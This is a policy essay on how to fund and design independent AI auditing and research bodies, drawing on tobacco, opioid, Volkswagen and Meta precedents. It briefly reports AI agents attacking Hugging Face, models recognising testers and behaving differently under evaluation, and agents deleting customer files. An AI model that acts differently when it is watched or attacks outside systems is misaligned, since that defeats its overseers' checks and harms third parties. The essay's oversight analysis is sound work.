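According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

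Insurers also need a reason to be involved. Some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, and to require explicit cover when they buy AI services. Koivula and Tlaie add that the law must make developers liable for the harm they cause, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one.

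Even then, an insurer that wants a developer's business may be lenient, and it may not share the audit. Insurance could pay for checks on common, moderate losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but it is a poor source of money for research on catastrophes.

### What New Mexico won from Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta is a clear recent example of a court making a technology company pay for the harm it did. The state sued in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and awarded $375 million in penalties. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled the platforms a public nuisance and ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

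The judgment published by New Mexico Courts (2026) allocates $420 million of the fund to treatment and $90 million to screening. Only $9 million, or 1.6%, is for running, improving and evaluating these programs. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but the judge allowed five years because a longer plan would treat harms that don't exist yet. He also wrote that Meta "cannot be required to fund continuous oversight" of the money. This reasoning suits a fund for cleaning up existing harms, but it would rule out requiring a company to fund a permanent watchdog.

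New Mexico also asked for a child safety monitor, and the judge refused. He compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor would normally check whether known pollutants were within acceptable limits. He thought the state wanted someone who would also pick the pollutants, set the limits and decide what the factory should make. Instead, Meta must file public reports on its own compliance twice a year. The state can ask any agency or outside body to review that compliance, and the judge may still appoint a monitor for a particular requirement if disputes about it keep recurring.

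A request for an AI monitor could fail for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues note that organizations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and that the standard for passing a test is often unwritten. An attorney general would have a better chance with a list of measurable duties, such as reporting serious incidents within three days.

The judgment is more useful on access. Meta has to keep its data library open to outside researchers. University research boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies and which projects have merit. An order like this could stop a company from cutting off a watchdog that displeases it, without costing the company much.

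Meta plans to appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, so the final payment may be years away. A settlement could be faster and include terms that this judge wouldn't impose, such as decades of funding for an independent body. The tobacco settlement created the Truth Initiative this way. But the company has to agree to the terms and can ask for something in return, as the tobacco companies did when they asked for a ban on "vilification".

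### Lawsuits against AI developers

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. In September, he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without "third-party guardrails" and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Of the current cases, this one comes closest to asking a court to impose outside oversight on a developer. But he requested a temporary injunction, which would normally last only while the case continues.

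The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post that relays Reuters reporting. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. The tobacco and opioid settlements also grew out of suits by many states, so these cases could eventually lead to a common settlement, though it is too early to estimate its size.

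Families have also sued AI companies. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) mentions a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's death from an overdose. Damages in such a case go to the family, so the suit is unlikely to fund a watchdog, but it could reveal internal documents that a watchdog could use.

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, relying partly on warnings by the companies' own executives. They are asking for an injunction to halt development of the most advanced models, so even a complete victory might produce no money for oversight. A settlement could include a monitor, but the plaintiffs would have to accept continued development under supervision.

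### The federal ban on payments to third parties

Federal prosecutors would find it hard to fund an AI research institute through a settlement. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told Justice Department staff that, outside "limited circumstances", a settlement should not make a defendant pay a private group that was neither a victim of the misconduct nor a party to the case. Her memo, *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Third-Party Settlements* (2025), doesn't define those circumstances. It probably allows payments to a monitor for work under the settlement, but it discourages an endowment for an independent institute.

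The policy has changed with each administration. Jeff Sessions, Trump's first attorney general, introduced the ban in 2017. He argued that settlement money should compensate victims, repair harm and punish offenders, and that the previous administration had made defendants pay outside groups with no part in the case. This is a fair concern, because prosecutors could use such payments to reward political allies with money that no legislature had approved. The Biden administration allowed the payments again in 2022.

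The 2025 memo still appears to be in force. Newswav's *Trump’s $1.8B ‘slush fund’ appears to violate a mandate* reports that in May 2026, former Justice Department officials cited it in criticizing the administration's own $1.8 billion compensation fund, which could pay people and groups who weren't part of the underlying lawsuit. A later attorney general could withdraw the memo as easily as Bondi issued it.

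The memo gives instructions only to Justice Department employees, so state attorneys general don't have to follow it. They enforce their own states' laws, and they negotiated the tobacco and opioid settlements. Their legislatures can still restrict them, as Oklahoma's did after the state's attorney general sent opioid money directly to a university. The memo also doesn't cover the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies and can settle its cases too.

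### Gifts that are hard to take back

A company or its foundation can give money without waiting for a court or a legislature. Wallsten wants an irrevocable endowment to separate the funder from the research, but irrevocability protects only money the donor has already handed over. Philip Morris International, for example, paid its foundation less than half of what it had promised.

The donor should therefore pay the whole amount at the start. At 5% interest, ten yearly payments of $30 million are worth about $232 million today. A company that offers the yearly payments but refuses to pay $232 million upfront may be short of cash, or it may want the option to stop paying. If it can't pay at once, the pledge should be a contract that the recipient can enforce in court, with no exception for a change in the company's strategy or for a report the company dislikes.

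The agreement should also give the donor no right to take back the money if the body closes or changes its research. The remaining funds could go to another charity with the same purpose, so the donor would gain nothing by forcing a closure. Restrictions on what the money can be used to study need as much care, because a gift "for research on the benefits of AI tutors" could be irrevocable and still keep researchers from studying anything that could hurt the donor.

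If an institute received $300 million of stock in an AI company as a gift, a damaging report about the company could reduce the institute's own endowment. The institute should therefore sell the shares soon after receiving them. The OpenAI Foundation has the same conflict as a donor, because most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

Gifts work better for bodies that don't need access to the companies' systems. Wallsten's institute would study companies' incentives and governments' rules, so it wouldn't need proprietary models or training data. Once it had its endowment, an angry donor could do little to stop its work. An auditor with the same endowment, though, would still have to ask the company for access to its next model.

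## How should an AI auditing and research body be designed?

The bodies that other industries have paid for are the best available guide to designing one for AI. Fourteen bodies and funds compare like this:

| Body | Payer | Who appoints the leaders? | Who controls the spending? | How long does the money last? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies | The companies | A board of scientists, but the companies' lawyers for some projects | As long as the companies chose to pay | Served the companies |
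| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Philip Morris International | The foundation | The foundation, within a field its payer set | Twelve years promised, about six paid | Never widely trusted |
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle makers | Both payers together | Its board and committees of scientists | Five years at a time | Published costly findings and kept its funding |
| Truth Initiative | Tobacco companies | Associations of state officials, directly or indirectly | Its board | Most payments ended after five years, but savings remain | Published costly findings and survived a lawsuit |
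| States' tobacco money | Tobacco companies | Voters | Legislatures | Forever, but shrinking | Mostly went to other purposes |
| Oklahoma's tobacco trust | Tobacco companies | Seven state officials, one director each | Its directors, who spend only the earnings | Permanently | Kept its money and purpose |
| Opioid settlement money | Opioid companies | Voters | State and local governments | Up to 18 years | Much reached treatment, but about a fifth is hard to trace |
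| Opioid distributors' monitor | The distributors | The states, from both sides' candidates | The monitor, under a cap | Five years | Unknown, because the reports aren't public |
| Electrify America | Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Volkswagen, with regulators' approval | Ten years | Built a network quickly, at first without performance standards |
| Volkswagen trust | Volkswagen | A court | States and tribes | Until it is spent | Stayed on its purpose in California |
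| Volkswagen's monitor | Volkswagen | The Justice Department, from Volkswagen's candidates | Volkswagen and the monitor agreed on the fee | Three years | Unknown, because the fullest reports stayed confidential |
| PCAOB | Public companies, by law | The SEC | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval | As long as the law stands | Tough on audit firms, exposed to the government |
| Prince William Sound council | Alyeska | Local towns and groups | The council | As long as oil flows | Published costly findings and kept its funding |
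| Oversight Board | Meta | Meta at first, later the board | Trustees | Until the trust is empty, unless Meta adds more | Often rules against Meta, but on narrow questions |

The Health Effects Institute, the Truth Initiative, the PCAOB and the Alaskan council have the best records of publishing unwelcome findings and surviving. The industry could not choose the leaders alone at any of them. Long-term funding is less closely linked to independence. Tobacco companies funded their own council for four decades and it did not become independent, while the Health Effects Institute has never been promised more than five years of funding at a time.

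A funder's control over appointments does not always predict whether a body will be independent or trusted. Bylaws kept Philip Morris International from appointing its foundation's board, but the foundation still failed to win trust. Meta picked the Oversight Board's first leaders, yet in its first five rulings the board overturned four of Meta's decisions.

These cases can't prove much. Six of the watchdogs and research bodies had a fairly clear outcome. Four succeeded, and the two tobacco-funded research bodies failed. Only the Council for Tobacco Research, one of the two failures, had leaders chosen by its funders alone. Even if appointments made no difference, there would be a one in three chance of finding that body among the failures. The industries also differed in honesty, and each body had several rules at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one rule. The principles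 below are therefore reasonable bets, some better supported than others.

### Money that payers and governments can't withhold

A company should owe its payments before anyone knows what the auditors will find, and it should have no way to get the money back. Lorillard sued the Truth Initiative over its ads but couldn't stop the scheduled payments, whereas Philip Morris International could cut its payments to its foundation. The main exception is the Health Effects Institute, which depends on renewable funding and had still produced nearly 400 studies, reanalyses and reviews by 2022, according to Greenbaum. But its two kinds of funder want different things, and AI companies have no such counterweight unless a government also contributes funding.

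*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compulsory pooled fund to pay licensed AI auditors. Under the proposal, the law would require payment in advance and specify what happens to unspent money and what happens if a payer goes bankrupt. The law should also avoid conditions like the market-share threshold that ended most of the Truth Initiative's income.

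Funding should cover several years at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which looks at evaluators in Africa, finds that short projects can produce good individual evaluations but don't sustain a team that follows a model through its updates. A large enough trust can solve this problem, but Meta's is too small.

The money should also never enter a state treasury. Minnesota's legislature emptied the state's own tobacco endowment in 2003 but couldn't take the money a court had given to a separate nonprofit. Mississippi's court order gave weaker protection because the money belonged to the state first. Private ownership doesn't protect money completely, though. By law, the fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) isn't public money, but federal budget cuts still apply to it.

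Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. A fund with compulsory income does need an outside check to stop it from overcharging, but the SEC has used this power to shrink the PCAOB and change its priorities. A safer rule would let the government reject an increase but not impose a cut. If the government and the fund disagreed, the previous year's budget would continue, adjusted for inflation.

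### Leaders and auditors that companies don't choose

Several parties should appoint the board's members to fixed terms. These rules protected Oklahoma's tobacco trust when legislators tried to make its directors easy to dismiss. But good appointment rules can't make up for a bad funding agreement, as Philip Morris International's foundation showed.

An AI audit fund might have nine directors who each serve a single six-year term, with three seats changing every two years. State attorneys general, universities, consumer groups, insurers and scientific academies could each name one or two. A government that gained control of every appointment would still need two rounds, two years apart, to replace a majority. Because directors could not be reappointed, they also would not have to please anyone to keep their seats.

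AI companies should not follow Meta in picking the first directors. Wallsten draws on research about public agencies, which found that founders have the most influence when an agency is created, because they write their preferences into its rules. Wallsten's rules for an endowed institute give donors no board seats, no veto and no right to take money back.

Someone other than the company should also assign its auditor. The Gujarat experiment supports this, although it also changed the auditors' pay and added repeat checks. A possible drawback is that companies may tell an assigned auditor less. Credit rating agencies paid by bond issuers may have predicted defaults better because issuers told them more. An assigned AI auditor would therefore need a right to information that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

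Kalkar and colleagues describe a system in which auditors would bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and what access they needed. A committee with fixed terms would first rule out technically inadequate bids, then compare prices among the rest. Auditors who had done well in earlier quality reviews would have an advantage. The company being audited could object that an auditor had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The committee could also draw at random from the adequate bids, which would sometimes pass over the best one but would keep auditors from trying to become the committee's favorites.

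The auditor shouldn't sell anything else to the companies it audits. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

### Access

Guaranteed access matters more in AI than in most of the older cases. The Health Effects Institute has done well without it, but it studies outdoor air, which researchers can sample without a company's permission. An AI fund's contracts should guarantee the same access that regulators have, as the Alaskan council's contract does.

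Even investigators working inside a company can have too little access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the six days that METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to analyze that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

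Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work on risk. If evaluators asked for more, the company would have to agree or give them a specific reason for refusing. Kalkar and colleagues add an arbitrator who would make binding decisions. The company could offer a substitute for what the auditors requested, and the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough.

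Auditors could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Laws and customers that require a successful audit should treat this as a failure to pass. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better by withholding evidence than by sharing it.

The duty to share information should cover models that other organizations use in their own products. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency failed to give state auditors the complete and timely data they requested.

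### Publication

Before auditors start work, their contract should give them the right to publish their findings. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) recommends this timing because there are no findings to suppress yet.

METR's work with Anthropic shows that a company can share secrets with a reviewer without controlling its conclusions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and publicly assessed the redactions against four criteria. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic still gave METR more access in October, which is encouraging, but it could have reduced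 it instead.

An AI auditing body has good reasons to keep some criticism private for a while. An AI company needs time to fix a security hole before anyone describes it in public. The PCAOB temporarily keeps some of audit firms' problems secret, which encourages the firms to fix them.

Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions were material to their conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report only to the company and the auditors' overseer. The public would get combined results from many audits and a structured statement of each audit's scope, overall result and limitations.

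Outsiders probably can't judge from a statement like this whether the auditor was strict. The opioid distributors' monitor gives full reports to a committee of states, and nobody else can tell how good those reports are. An AI audit fund should publish the reports themselves, with redactions. An arbitrator who can read the unredacted report should settle disputes over redactions within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

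The contract should not limit criticism in any other way. The Truth Initiative won its case over the ban on "vilification", but it had already dropped or softened ads because of the ban. It could also afford years in court, whereas a small audit firm might tone down its report to avoid a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues would protect companies from false accusations by letting them correct factual errors in a draft. The final record could include the company's objections and how the auditors dealt with them.

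### Enforcement and repeat checks

The fund should publish audited accounts, and its charter should name one official who can go to court if the fund misuses money or a company refuses to pay. New York's opioid money has three overseers, and each could leave the work to the others. The White House accord with AI companies has no enforcer. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Stan reports that the administration announced the companies' deadlines in a post on X.

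The Truth Initiative showed that a body with a good board can stay independent without an outside enforcer, but critics of its spending had nowhere to take their complaints. A state attorney general could enforce an AI fund's rules on expenses and conflicts of interest, with no power over audit findings. Each party that appoints directors should be able to sue if the attorney general does nothing.

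A second team should repeat some of the auditors' tests. If an auditor falsifies five results and the second team repeats a random fifth of all the tests, the team has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of repeating at least one of the falsified ones. Checks like these work best when the company doesn't choose its auditor. In US financial auditing, companies choose their own auditors, and PCAOB inspectors still find many poor audits.

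Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing some audits at random, and others because the stakes are high or someone has made a credible complaint. If an auditor's conclusions lacked support, the auditor would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original auditors could veto.

Repeating an AI test is harder than measuring a chimney again. The developer has to preserve the exact version of the model, and the model may behave differently with someone it recognizes as a tester. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the user, but newer models' reasoning doesn't. The second team should therefore run some tests through ordinary customer accounts. It could also examine samples of real use, though Steinhardt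 warns that such samples don't help anticipate new problems.

### Why the audit fund and the research institute should be separate

An AI watchdog has to pay for audits of particular companies and study the industry as a whole, and these two jobs need different rules.

| | Audit fund | Research institute |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Assigns and pays auditors | Studies companies' incentives, safety policies and AI laws |
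| What access does it need? | Confidential records, staff and unreleased models | Mostly public information |
| Can it argue for new laws? | No | Yes |
| Where does its money come from? | A levy that grows with the industry | An endowment |
| How long should it last? | As long as companies develop frontier models | As long as its research is useful |

Wallsten compares an institute that works without access to companies' models to early nuclear strategists, who didn't need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory. If the institute shared staff with the audit fund, those employees would know companies' secrets, and the companies would have a reason to demand control over what those employees published.

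The two bodies also need different rules on advocacy. An AI auditor should avoid taking policy positions, as the Health Effects Institute does, because a company could use the auditor's campaign for a new law to discredit an accurate report. But a research institute that finds a law isn't working should be free to propose a better one.

Separating auditing from research makes it harder for researchers to get the evidence they need from audits. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving them anonymous, combined findings. But the White House accord has only six companies, so researchers could often guess which one a finding was about. The fund may have to wait until a problem has appeared at several companies.

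A third body should license the auditors and review their work. Kalkar and colleagues would put the audit fund inside this body but govern it separately. Complete separation would be safer, because a government that took over the licensing body might otherwise gain control of the fund too.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, created a licensing system that lets a state agency approve auditors that show expertise, independence and documented methods, though AI companies don't have to use them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and Kalkar and colleagues note that its law calls for auditors who are "financially independent" of the developers. Paying auditors through a pooled fund could be a simple way for companies to comply, depending on how Illinois interprets that phrase.

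### The budget

Suppose the two bodies need $100 million a year, with $88 million for the audit fund and $12 million, Wallsten's figure, for the institute. For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues.

If the fund spent $60 million of its budget on auditing six companies, it would spend $10 million on each. At an assumed cost of $400,000 a year per auditor, this would pay for 25 auditors per company, or 150 in total. The other $28 million would cover repeat checks, training, arbitration and administration.

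An endowment that pays out 4% a year would have to be $2.5 billion to provide the whole $100 million:

$100 million ÷ 0.04 = $2.5 billion

If six companies split this equally, each would pay about $417 million. The $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in its evaluation program with Accenture would cover 40% of the total.

An endowment can sustain a 4% payout forever only if its investments earn at least 4% a year above inflation. If they earned 2%, the $2.5 billion would run out after about 35 years. In one passage, Wallsten suggests that $250 million would fund the institute in perpetuity, which means spending 4.8% a year. Even with returns of 4% above inflation, that endowment would last only about 46 years. Funding the same spending at a 4% payout would require $300 million.

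A levy needs almost no capital at the start. At the 0.05% rate Koivula and Tlaie propose, it would raise $100 million a year if companies spent $200 billion a year on general-purpose AI. The income would grow as the companies did, which suits an audit fund because there would probably be more to audit. But it would fall in a slump, when companies might be cutting their own safety teams.

A mixture of endowment and levy seems best. The institute would get its $300 million endowment, and a levy would provide the audit fund's $88 million a year. The fund would start with a reserve of $176 million, enough for two years without any income. The starting capital would total $476 million, less than a fifth of what a full endowment would require.

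Wallsten proposes raising the institute's endowment during its first two years and using its early research to attract donors. This is risky if the donors are AI companies, because the institute would have a reason not to offend them while it was asking for $300 million. The companies should pay, or sign legally enforceable pledges, before the institute publishes anything.

Now suppose that a company responsible for 30% of the payments leaves:

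| Funding | Capital at the start | Yearly income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | $2.5 billion | $100 million |
| Levy at a fixed rate | None | $70 million |
| Levy with a fixed total | None | $100 million, but the others pay 43% more |
| Mixture, with a fixed-rate levy | $476 million | $73.6 million, plus the reserve |

The PCAOB uses the fixed-total method. This protects its income, but an AI body would have only a handful of payers, so one departure would greatly increase the others' bills. A cap on annual increases could spread out the rise. If the remaining companies' bills could rise by at most 20% a year, their payments to the audit fund would go from $61.6 million to $73.9 million in the first year and reach the full $88 million in the second. The reserve would cover the first-year shortfall of about $14 million.

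### Four attacks on the design

Suppose a company that pays into the fund sues over a harsh report, as Lorillard did over the Truth Initiative's ads. It couldn't recover its payments and would have no "vilification" clause to use. The reserve would pay the fund's lawyers and should also cover the auditors' legal costs. A federal draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further by protecting licensed auditors from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct.

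The company could still delay the report by asking a court to block publication while it argued that the report contained trade secrets. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, so a six-month delay could make the report three models out of date. Arbitration over redactions would help, but a court could still block publication. If the company challenged the levy, the law should require it to pay first and refund the money if it won.

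The institute is fairly safe from a hostile legislature because a private charity owns its endowment. The audit fund is much more exposed, since a legislature could abolish the levy. The Alaskan council has both a law and a contract behind it, and an AI fund could copy this by exempting companies from the levy if they signed a five-year contract to pay the same amount and provide the same access.

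If the legislature then repealed the levy, the contracts would continue until they expired. With the reserve, audits could go on for up to seven years, long enough for a different majority to restore the law. But if the law were not restored, the companies would have little reason to renew the contracts. Congress could also override a state levy, and the federal draft bill would override some state AI laws.

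If a company that pays into the fund leaves the market, the reserve and the cap would deal with the lost money. The fund would also have one fewer company to audit if that company had really stopped developing AI. Losing access to the company's models and records could be a bigger problem, because customers may keep using the models after the company closes or someone buys it. The contract should therefore bind any buyer and require the company to preserve its models and records for several years.

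A company might also move its headquarters and claim to have left the jurisdiction. Alyeska couldn't move its pipeline, but an AI company can serve customers from almost anywhere. The levy should therefore apply to every large developer that sells in the jurisdiction, wherever it is based.

A company can learn an auditor's plans by hiring its staff. KPMG recruited people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and learned which KPMG audits the inspectors would examine. An AI fund can make such information less useful by choosing its repeat checks at random shortly before they begin. It could also copy the rule that barred Volkswagen from hiring its monitor for two years after the monitoring ended. Such a rule binds the company, so the fund wouldn't have to pursue its own former employees.

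Auditors need some compensation for giving up these jobs. If 15 auditors left each year and the fund paid each $200,000 during a waiting period, it would cost $3 million a year, or about 3% of the fund's budget. But this wouldn't stop an auditor from joining a different AI company, and a ban on working for any of them would put many good people off auditing, so the design handles this attack less well than the other three.

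### Objections

One objection is that the directors would answer to no one. Wallsten acknowledges that RAND, the research organization he takes as a model, had enormous influence without democratic oversight. The audit fund would have much less power than this suggests, because its auditors couldn't stop a company from releasing an AI model. Kalkar and colleagues describe audit findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators and courts would decide what to do about them. Public accounts, fixed terms and an enforcer would also make it hard for directors to misuse the money for long.

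Wallsten wants outsiders with no stake in the institute's survival to review its work. If the institute hadn't demonstrably informed a single decision by a government or company after five years, he would revise or abandon the design. This test is useful, but applying it automatically would be dangerous because governments and companies could get rid of an institute by ignoring it. The reviewers should also check whether the institute's research was correct.

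A more serious difficulty is the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized organizations employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. A fund that tried to hire 150 auditors at once would have to recruit much of the existing field or lower its standards. Random assignment also achieves little if only two firms are qualified, or if all the firms share friends and opinions.

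The fund should therefore start with fewer audits and spend more on training. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists from several organizations. People who had recently worked for an AI company could do narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing auditors' skills with simulated cases hidden among their normal work. These measures would widen the pool of auditors, but probably not within a year.

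Smaller AI companies may worry about the cost. A startup that spends $200 million a year on general-purpose AI would owe only $100,000 under the 0.05% levy, even if its audit cost $2 million. Larger companies would pay the difference. But the startup's engineers would still have to spend time answering the auditors' questions, and Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups might give up on launching products if they couldn't cope with an audit.

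The law could exempt companies whose models are more than a year behind the best ones, the cutoff Brundage and colleagues use for frontier AI. But a specialized model can be dangerous without being generally capable, so regulators would need the power to add companies as well as to exempt them quickly.

The last objection is that AI changes faster than the rules for auditing it. Regulators first defined frontier models partly by the computing power used in pretraining, the initial stage of training. Later stages of training, and the computing power a model uses while answering, then became more important. A law that listed particular tests would become outdated in the same way.

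The law should specify the things that change slowly, such as who pays, who appoints the directors and who can publish. A standards body could update the tests quickly, and every audit conclusion would expire when the company made a significant change to the model. The standards body could also use the same power to weaken the tests, so it should have to publish its reasons for each change. The fund should run the old and new tests side by side for a while so that outsiders can see whether the new ones find fewer problems.
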